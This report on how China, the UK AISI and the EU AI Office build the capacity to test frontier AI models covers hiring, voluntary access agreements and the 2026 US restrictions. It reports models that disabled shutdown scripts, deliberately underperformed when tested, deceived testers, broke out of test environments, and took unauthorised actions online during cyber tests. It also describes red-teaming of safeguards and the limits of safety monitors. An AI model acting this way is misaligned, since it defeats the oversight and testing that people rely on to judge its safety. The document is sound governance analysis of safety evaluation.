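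In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. It says some of these dangers have already occurred, and describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into a real system. It concludes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable.

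TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports, not to tests by Chinese officials. The framework is good evidence that people close to the regulator follow the research, but it doesn't show that they could reproduce the findings. It is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. So the tests with known pass marks still focus mainly on content rules, though the guidance no longer does.

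Drafting these documents is one way for the state to learn. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's own data and technology support centre helped write the framework under the regulator's guidance. Research institutes and companies also took part. The content standard had 41 drafting organisations, including the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. More than half were companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. Officials on such a committee hear directly from engineers who build the models, which few other governments can arrange at home. But the companies also help write the tests they will have to pass, so the danger of information capture that von Knebel describes applies here too.

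### The laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published some of the most detailed work in China on frontier AI risks. In July 2025 it released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an evaluation of models from Chinese and foreign developers, including DeepSeek, Google and Mistral. The tests covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between models.

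The researchers judged results against two thresholds. The yellow line was an early warning that a model needed stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The red line marked a danger serious enough to justify suspending the model's development or deployment.

No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's minds. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, crossed it for self-replication or for deception and scheming. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and wanted more detailed study before saying more.

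These results describe the models of mid-2025, and the reassuring result on cyberattacks is certainly out of date. The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, includes harder hacking scenarios and tests of whether one model can persuade another. The laboratory also studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools, and tested ways to reduce the risks. The update covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical weapons.

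The work is similar to AISI's, and the 2025 report cites the British institute's Inspect software. But Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise, ran the biological and chemical tests for the Shanghai team, and the laboratory's thresholds are not binding. If a model crossed a red line, the laboratory could publish the finding, but only the developer or the regulator could stop the release.

Other research bodies do similar work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of frontier-risk tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Several of the researchers work at the academy's Institute of Automation, which also helped draft the national content standard. This directly links people who study frontier risks with people who write the rules, but the standard does not cover frontier risks.

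The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, works more closely with companies. According to *AI Safety in China #19*, it runs the secretariat of an industry alliance, and 17 Chinese companies had endorsed the alliance's AI safety commitments by early 2025. The commitments are voluntary and give the academy no power to inspect a model. The academy was not among the drafters of the content standard, so what it learns from companies may not reach the internet regulator easily.

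### The November 2026 statements

On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. The reports gave no timetable.

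The promise is better evidence of the capacity China will need than of the capacity it has. Officials now mostly see a model when it is nearly ready for public release. To check standards on development, they would have to understand training runs and perhaps models that a company uses only internally, which is much harder than questioning a chatbot. The commission did not say who would do this.

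Thirteen days later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the global governance of AI. The essay said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that threaten human survival. It also argued that traditional evaluation methods cannot predict the limits of advanced agents, and called for technical monitoring, safety testing, early warning and emergency response.

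*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay does not call for slowing down. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the wording was probably deliberate.

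青原's essay is weak evidence of technical capacity because it cites no Chinese test of a frontier model. An earlier commentary on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), suggests where some of the concern comes from. It relies on OpenAI's own disclosures to describe how the company's models broke into Hugging Face. European politicians also had to learn of the incident from those disclosures.

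Having leading developers at home evidently does not help China test closed American models. Chinese testers cannot download Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

### Real capacity or diplomacy

Analysts disagree most about the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several research institutions launched in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended, describes it as China's apparent response to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

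One view is that China created the association mainly for diplomacy. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, noted that the International Network of safety institutes had left China out, and interpreted the new body as a bid to join international discussions. The association's Chinese name describes a research network, and a few days before its inaugural event in Paris, DigiChina could not tell who led it, if anyone did. That fits the diplomatic view, since a body meant to test models would need staff and a director before holding an event.

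Other analysts take the association more seriously. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China but expects substantial challenges at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts China among the few jurisdictions with a dedicated safety institute. It says the association has leading experts but faces obstacles to turning their ambition into influence.

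Both views can be right, because an association formed for diplomacy can have members who are good at testing. The Shanghai and Beijing evaluations show that Chinese institutions have people who can design and run frontier tests, which strongly supports the view that China has real capacity spread across institutions.

The evidence is weaker on whether the state can use what China's AI experts know. The regulator has access to models and can delay a launch, but its known tests provide little information about dangerous capabilities. The laboratories have better tests but no known right to see a model before release. Some expertise is also outside the state. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to manage the risks of models that anyone can download. Its listed contributors all work for Concordia AI or the developer Z.ai.

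Chinese agencies may well test for these dangers in secret, and the government has so much authority over its companies that it could quickly bring laboratories and the regulator together. The clearest public sign that it had done so would be a test of dangerous capabilities in the filing process, with a pass mark and a named body to run it.

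## Hiring and keeping technical staff

Domestic standards committees let Chinese officials meet the engineers who build frontier models. Most other governments have to hire such engineers away from companies that pay far more than governments can. They compete by loosening their hiring rules and offering work that companies cannot. Britain has gone much further in this than the EU.

### The pay gap

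OpenAI's British subsidiary recruits in the same city as AISI. Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026) reports that it employed an average of 110 people that year, at a cost of about £2.3 million each. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, divides the total into £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares. Salaries alone therefore came to about £790,000 per person. A year earlier, pay and shares together had averaged £1.1 million per person.

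A few huge awards can pull up an average like this, and the shares are worth only what investors will pay for them. But the average may well be too low for AI researchers, the people AISI most wants, because they get the largest packages and the office also employs sales and policy staff. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reported that by November 2026 Anthropic's staff were costing it over $100,000 per person per month.

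Paying £2.3 million to each of AISI's 100 or so technical staff would cost more than three times its annual budget. A government therefore has to find people willing to earn much less, and pay them enough that they can afford to accept.

### How AISI recruits

In August 2026, the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) listed five pay levels, with most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) had reported that pay was capped at £145,000 for everyone except senior leaders.

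AISI reaches these figures by adding a "technical allowance" to a civil service salary. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The job is outside the pay framework that normally covers the government's digital specialists. The total of £145,000 is generous by civil service standards. It is five-sixths of the maximum salary that AISI's parent department offered in February 2026 for one of its most senior officials, a director general to run its work on AI and emerging technology (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*).

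The government's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary and excludes the allowance, so the package is somewhat less generous than it appears from the headline figure. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved some of the allowance into base salary since an earlier advertisement, *Cyber Security Researcher*, which offered the same total pay at the three middle levels. At Level 5, the base has risen from £55,805 to £61,620, which adds nearly £1,700 a year to the pension contribution without changing total pay. AISI's pay ranges at those levels had stayed the same while company pay was climbing steeply.

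Slow hiring was a problem as well as pay. The British civil service normally has to choose staff through fair and open competition, which takes time, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates its hiring, can by law exempt appointments when the needs of the service justify it. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how AISI obtained an exemption. AISI approached the commission in 2024 and argued that its team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The candidates were also used to an industry in which people can apply for a job and start within a week.

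The commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people without open competition, for agreed types of role, if the candidates went through technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored how AISI used this freedom, then expanded the pilot and let the department make more exceptions. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

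This account comes from the regulator and quotes only people involved in the scheme. It does not state how many people AISI hired this way or how much time it saved. AISI's selection process still looks slow compared with the one-week norm. The August advertisement lists five stages after the written application: a screening interview, a take-home test, a technical interview, a behavioural interview and a conversation with senior leaders. The exemption has probably reduced paperwork more than assessment, which is sensible for a body whose reputation depends on the skill of its staff.

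The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Careers* page says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, although other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. But common levels of security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the August advertisement asked for five. A researcher arriving from San Francisco could therefore take some jobs at AISI but would struggle to get one that involves secret material.

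Instead of money, AISI mostly offers access. Its staff can test several frontier models before release, with plenty of computing power and no product to ship, and their findings go to the Prime Minister's office. They can publish and work with outside researchers, although The New York Times reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

AISI's offer has attracted some people with excellent alternatives. Xander Davies, a Harvard-trained computer scientist who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. Many of his colleagues gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some called a "tour of duty", according to The New York Times. These examples include only people who accepted, and nobody has published a count of those who turned AISI down.

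The AI Security Institute hired senior people first. Less than three months after its founding, its staff had over 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind as chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became chief technology officer. The institute also recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge in its first 11 weeks. Well-known researchers probably made later hiring easier, because young engineers who accept lower pay will want to learn from good colleagues.

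### How the AI Office recruits

The AI Office must follow the European Commission's ordinary staffing rules. Its first call for technology specialists, in March 2024, was for contract agents, a category of temporary staff (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The AI Office is hiring*). The Commission's July 2026 call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, is also for contract agents. The roughly 40 posts planned for 2027 depend on the budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years.

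Applicants to the EU's AI Office must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, so an Irish machine-learning engineer who speaks only English does not qualify. They register in a general EU recruitment database and send a separate form to the AI Office. When a post opens, officials search the forms for the best matches. Those candidates may then take a computer-based multiple-choice test or attend an interview, but passing the test does not guarantee an offer.

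Someone with a permanent job at an AI company would have to apply by September 2026 for a one-year contract that might begin in 2027. A person determined to work on AI regulation may accept those terms, but others will have taken other jobs by then.

*Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a 2025 article from the AI news site Transformer, reported that recent postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very low taxes. Selection took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also gives money to Transformer's publisher. The office was also under pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff across 27 member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was an unwritten political wish, not a formal rule.

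Better administration would not solve every hiring problem. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, said that few AI experts are European citizens, and that those in demand often move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

The AI Office still hired some strong people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit hired Jan Brauner from Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But when Transformer published its findings, the safety unit still had no permanent head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for that post had closed in December 2024. At least two people had left the office for AISI in 2025, according to their LinkedIn posts.

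Two departures are too few to prove much, and one of the AI Office's best-known recruits had moved in the opposite direction. AISI's higher pay is an attraction, with a ceiling worth about $195,000 in May 2026. But the EU's low taxes close part of that gap, and both employers pay so much less than the companies that money alone is unlikely to determine where researchers work. The nationality rule seems more important because it prevents the AI Office from considering most American, British, Canadian, Indian and Chinese researchers, even those willing to take a pay cut.

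Recruitment in 2026 filled some gaps. Politis reported that by August the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. If this is the post advertised in 2024, it took well over a year to fill. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the AI Office planned to hire 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement. McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies as its new powers took effect.

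The July 2026 call also shows that the Commission knows what skills it lacks. It describes ten kinds of technology specialist, including people who can test models for dangerous abilities, study their internal workings or secure them against theft. But some of the 40 posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and the rules on citizenship, languages and contracts still apply to all of them, so the new posts are not much easier to fill. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported on a New York Times investigation which found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement, and that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

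The EU could speed up hiring and offer longer first contracts mostly through administrative changes. Opening technical posts to non-Europeans would be harder politically, because the AI Office can fine foreign companies and some governments would object to foreign citizens preparing the cases. AISI has no such powers, so Britain could relax its nationality rules with less political opposition.

### Borrowing people

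A government can also use experts who never join its permanent staff. People on secondment usually keep their job, and often their salary, with their home employer, which avoids both the pay gap and the fear of a short contract. AISI uses both secondments and consulting contracts. These arrangements still involve some red tape. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) counts every senior secondment as an exception to the normal rules, even when the person won an open competition on merit. A secondee from an AI company also has a conflict of interest.

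Governments can also lend staff to one another. AISI's April 2024 agreement with its American counterpart provided for joint tests and transfers of expert staff. A smaller institute could use such a transfer to place an engineer on a large testing team for a few months.

Part-time posts can attract academics who do not want to give up a laboratory, and can keep staff who would otherwise leave. When Leung stepped back from full-time government work in September 2026 for personal reasons, the government made her AISI's vice-chair. She also holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI can still draw on her knowledge, but a part-time adviser cannot run a research programme or deal with a sudden crisis as a full-time officer can.

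The AI Office relies on a scientific panel of 60 independent, part-time experts, which gives it access to specialists it could not employ full-time. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It has met so few times that it has probably replaced little of the office's daily technical work.

A government can also buy a finished test without employing the person who invented it. In November 2024 AISI offered outsiders a bounty for new evaluations or for software that helps a model act as an agent. The government's own engineers still have to keep the test up to date, because most tests soon become too easy for newer models.

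### How long people stay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lost several of its leaders in 2026. In June, its *About* page listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Leung as chief technology officer, Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director. By November, the careers page listed Irving as the former chief scientist, and Leung had left her full-time post. De Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as AISI's directors.

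AISI had been looking for successors. In June it advertised for a chief research officer to lead the institute alongside the director (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*). In October it invited people interested in becoming research director to come forward through its job board. At least four of the board's eight listings were general calls of this kind, which help an employer keep a list of candidates for when someone leaves.

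Leadership changes show little about how long other technical staff stay. AISI's careers page and job advertisements do not give an average, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers typically leave after one year or four. The AI Office's call gives only a maximum length of stay.

Companies also have high turnover. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) cites data from People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years, but this is weaker evidence of departures. Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150%, so at least three in five must have been new, and the median would have been under a year even if nobody had left.

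The case against short stays follows from Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity. An engineer who leaves AISI takes away knowledge that reports do not contain, such as why a test gave misleading results or whom to call at a company when a model behaves strangely. The replacement may be just as talented but will repeat some of the same mistakes. Fixed-term hiring makes such losses regular. The British exemptions are meant to supply specialist skills for a limited period. In January 2026 the Civil Service Commission approved one such appointment, a 24-month term for a director of data at the water regulator Ofwat. If AISI's terms are similar, a new recruit could spend a large part of the contract learning how the institute works.

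One argument for short appointments is that knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly. Someone who left OpenAI in 2023 never worked on the models of 2026, but a new recruit may have helped train them. A short "tour of duty" also attracts people who would refuse to spend a whole career on government pay. People who leave may still be useful to governments. Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the AI Office, and a former director of AISI became the interim head of AI in its parent department.

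Both arguments are sound, because newcomers and long-serving staff know different things. Newcomers are the best source of recent knowledge about how companies build models, while only people who stay can know a government's own tests, past mistakes and working relationships. A government therefore needs both, and the worst outcome is for many long-serving staff to leave together. AISI has reduced this risk by putting much of its method into its Inspect software, which new staff can run and examine themselves. But software cannot preserve the trust that a chief scientist has built with developers, so AISI's leadership changes are more worrying than the same number of departures among junior engineers would be.

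Contract agents who joined the AI Office in 2024 will reach the six-year limit in 2030, even if the office keeps extending their one-year contracts. Outside experts want the office to have at least 160 supervisory staff by then. Unless it can move its early recruits to other contracts, it will have to replace its most experienced people while it is trying to grow.

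## Access to models by voluntary agreement

AISI has hired people who could be building frontier models, but it has no legal right to see a model before the public does, so it depends on agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These agreements have let it learn far more than a paying customer could, but its access proved easy to interrupt in 2026.

### What the companies have agreed

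In 2025 each company agreed a public memorandum with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department. Anthropic agreed to continue joint research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, according to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). OpenAI's commitments were vaguer. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists things that the partners "may" do, such as setting up a programme to share technical information.

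Google DeepMind went further in December, agreeing to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), runs for 36 months. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025), by Isaac and Larter of Google DeepMind, describes a separate research agreement in which the company also offered AISI proprietary data and joint publications.

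None of the three memoranda is legally binding. They don't specify how many days AISI gets with a model before release, what it must keep secret or who decides what it may publish. All three allow binding agreements alongside them, and Anthropic has mentioned its own agreement with AISI, so confidential contracts may settle some of these points.

The companies' accounts give a better idea of what happens in practice. AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI looked for weaknesses in prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again. The teams met about once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

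Anthropic gave AISI and the US centre several early versions of its classifiers, software that detects and blocks attempts to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily contact during critical phases and testing before and after release.

Some of this material has to stay secret because it would be very useful to an attacker. Anthropic gave the testers descriptions of known weaknesses and detailed lists of the requests its safeguards should block.

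AISI seems to have some freedom over what it publishes. When it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model, the Americans published their biology findings but AISI withheld its own, according to NIST, the American standards agency. In the summer of 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a cyber test, so companies either cannot veto unwelcome results or sometimes choose not to.

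Developers may see drafts of evaluations of their models. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, let Anthropic review and edit the summary of one evaluation before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). AISI's arrangements may differ.

### Levels of access

How much a tester can learn depends on which version of a model the company provides and how much of the model's workings the tester can see.

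| Access | What the tester gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that customers use | How the product behaves, and whether an outsider can get past its safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | A model that rarely or never refuses | What the model could do for someone who defeated the safeguards |
| Reasoning traces | The written working a model produces before it answers | Where it went wrong, or whether it suspected a test |
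| Details of the safeguards | Prototypes, classifier scores and internal rules | Which defence failed, and how close a failed attack came |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | How it works internally, and what further training could bring out |

OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI "helpful-only" versions of their models, which answer requests that the public product would refuse, because refusals can hide what a model can do. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences.

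Reasoning traces can show that a model failed a hacking task because of a trivial mistake that a better prompt might prevent. But they are an incomplete record of what happens inside a model and may omit the real reason for an action. The traces that OpenAI described sharing came from its safety monitors, which are separate models that check conversations for misuse. These traces helped AISI find gaps in the monitoring but did not show how the main model reasoned.

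More access also makes some results harder to interpret. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so AISI could keep trying attacks that would have got an ordinary user banned. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated methods to defeat the full set of safeguards, and developing those methods triggered many warnings. A real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding, so AISI's success showed that a weakness existed but not that an attacker was likely to find it.

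Neither company listed weights among what it shared in 2025. Without the weights, testers have to use the company's servers, cannot freely retrain the model, and must trust the company not to look at any secret test questions. They also lose the model when the company cuts off access, but AISI can keep the open-weight models it has downloaded.

Companies have a good reason not to share their model weights, since every extra copy is another target for thieves. Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October 2026 that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

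### The June export-control order

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for general use, had stronger safeguards. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

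The order covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those employed by Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Response to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspension* (2026). That document is an unofficial and apparently reworded copy of the company's statement, so its exact language is unreliable. Anthropic withdrew both models altogether, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

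The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with extra restrictions to address the government's concerns. Fable 5 was again available worldwide, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported. Mythos 5 was available only to selected American organisations, but AISI was still able to test it.

The order forced businesses abroad to find another model without warning. Foreign governments learned that testing a model did not secure their access to it. AISI had reportedly helped test both models before their launch, yet the order made no known exception for Britain. It is unclear whether AISI kept any access during those 19 days.

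The US government's control soon extended to which individual users got access. Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a programme that gave selected organisations access to their cybersecurity models. In July CNBC reported that the companies now needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

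### The interruption of September and October

Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The *System Card* (2026) describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version, to American organisations and did not give it to AISI before release. Jones reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days.

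AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 after the launch, as any customer could. But Fable 5.1 blocks many of the cyber and biological requests AISI would most want to test, so AISI had access to the same model in a much less useful form.

In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. When asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with the company.

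On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico cited a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

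The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received the models, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". This had been the policy for every new frontier model, the official said. A British official confirmed the request the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied, though both it and OpenAI declined to comment, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

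There is good evidence that Anthropic had already withheld one model that month. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model. Anthropic's announcement limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, and AISI's director acknowledged that the institute did not have it.

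The evidence for a second refusal is much weaker. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted one after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. But Kelly relied on Politico's report of the White House request, and Stan names only Mythos 5.1 as a model Anthropic held back.

It is also uncertain whether Anthropic itself chose to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that the White House's order prompted the restriction. That fits the official's claim of a general policy and Anthropic's statement that it was working with the US government to expand access. But AISI had tested Mythos 5 while that model was also limited to American organisations, and received Astra the week Mythos 5.1 came out.

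Anthropic may also have had its own reason to keep the model from British testers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company paused some outside cyber evaluations after the AISI test in which Mythos 5 acted without authorisation on the real internet. Pressure from Washington seems the likelier explanation, but the pause may have contributed. If it did, Britain needed to regain the company's confidence as well as get the White House's permission.

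On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give AISI early access without going against its wishes (relayed in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change. According to Butcher, the restored access also covered Google DeepMind, although Politico's report had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

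The interruption is usually given as 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but the request must have come earlier. AISI had been without access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days after the launch, and also during the period before release when its findings would have been most useful.

### What testing second costs

Even if the United States always shared models in the end, an ally that had to wait could lose most of its testing time. Consider a hypothetical case:

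- A company has a model ready 42 days before release.
- US agencies review it for 30 days, and no ally may see it until they finish.
- The ally has 42 − 30 = 12 days left.

Those 12 days include eight to ten working days, no more than METR had with Mythos 5.1. METR ran a small number of tests in its time and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. An ally that wanted to rely on its own tests would need more time.

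The loss is more serious for work like AISI's with OpenAI, in which the tester finds a weakness, the company fixes it and the tester tries again. At one round a week, 42 days allow six rounds and 12 days allow only one. Unless the company postpones the release, any delay in the American review also shortens the ally's time by the same number of days. A six-day overrun would lengthen the American review by a fifth and halve the ally's time, and a 12-day overrun would leave the ally no time at all.

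Testing at the same time would solve the problem, but it would defeat the White House's stated aim of securing American systems first. Testing after release is still useful because companies can update their safeguards, but some users may already have exploited the weaknesses by then.

### How far to rely on goodwill

The best argument for voluntary access is how much OpenAI and Anthropic shared with government testers in 2025. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared tools and safeguard details that were not public. A law can require a company to provide a model, but it can hardly make engineers build special versions for testers and discuss the results every week. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found an attack that got past them, and OpenAI concluded that continuing collaboration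 could achieve more than one-off tests before release.

These accounts come from the partners, who all benefit from presenting the collaboration as a success. They also mainly concern safeguards, where government and company interests largely coincide because companies want to fix weaknesses before criminals find them. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would test the relationship more. None of the memoranda requires a company to wait for AISI's results or act on them.

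Voluntary cooperation and legal powers are also compatible. A legal duty could guarantee a minimum, such as access to the model for a fixed period. Companies could choose to share more, since they would still want outsiders to find weaknesses.

A British law would offer limited protection against the US government. The September request seems to have had no legal force, so a legal duty to submit models in Britain would have given the companies a reason to refuse it. But in June the US government used export controls, which American companies must obey wherever their customers are. A company that could not obey both such an order and a British law would probably keep its model out of Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its memorandum is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

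Agreements between governments have not removed this risk either. The US administration had a technology agreement with Britain, published as the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*. In it, the administration had promised to advance the partnership between the US centre and AISI and to improve understanding of the most advanced models, but it still put its own tests first in September.

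Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should do more work that doesn't depend on privileged access, such as helping British testing companies and researching ways to verify what AI agents do. This would make AISI more resilient, but it would not replace the early warning about new models that voluntary access provides. That access is still worth having, provided ministers don't plan as though it were guaranteed.

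Britain regained its access by lobbying, and it could offer the services of one of the world's best-known testing bodies in return. Most governments have less to bargain with. The Australian Government (2026) published its own memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, ten weeks before the export-control order, but the memorandum was a statement of shared intent and could not exempt Australian users from the order.

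## Access to models by legal power

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to answer questions, provide a model for testing or take it off the European market, and to fine a company that refuses. By early December it had sent out many questions but had not announced any compulsory tests. The published agreements that Britain and Australia have with developers do not let either government demand access to a model.

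### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office, which does this work, is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, rather than an independent agency. It answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. Its safety unit examines the most capable models, while another unit handles regulation and compliance. Other units fund research and encourage European companies to use AI, so the office both supervises and promotes the industry.

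For general-purpose models, the Commission acts for all 27 member states and imposes the fines itself. Lawfare contrasts this with EU data protection law, which national authorities enforce, some of them understaffed and with inconsistent results. The office also oversees AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It therefore oversees ChatGPT as well as the OpenAI models that run it.

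The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the act's category for the most capable models. The act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Most providers of these models have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties.

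### Articles 91 to 93

The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its enforcement powers if these fall short, according to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Three articles of the act set out those powers.

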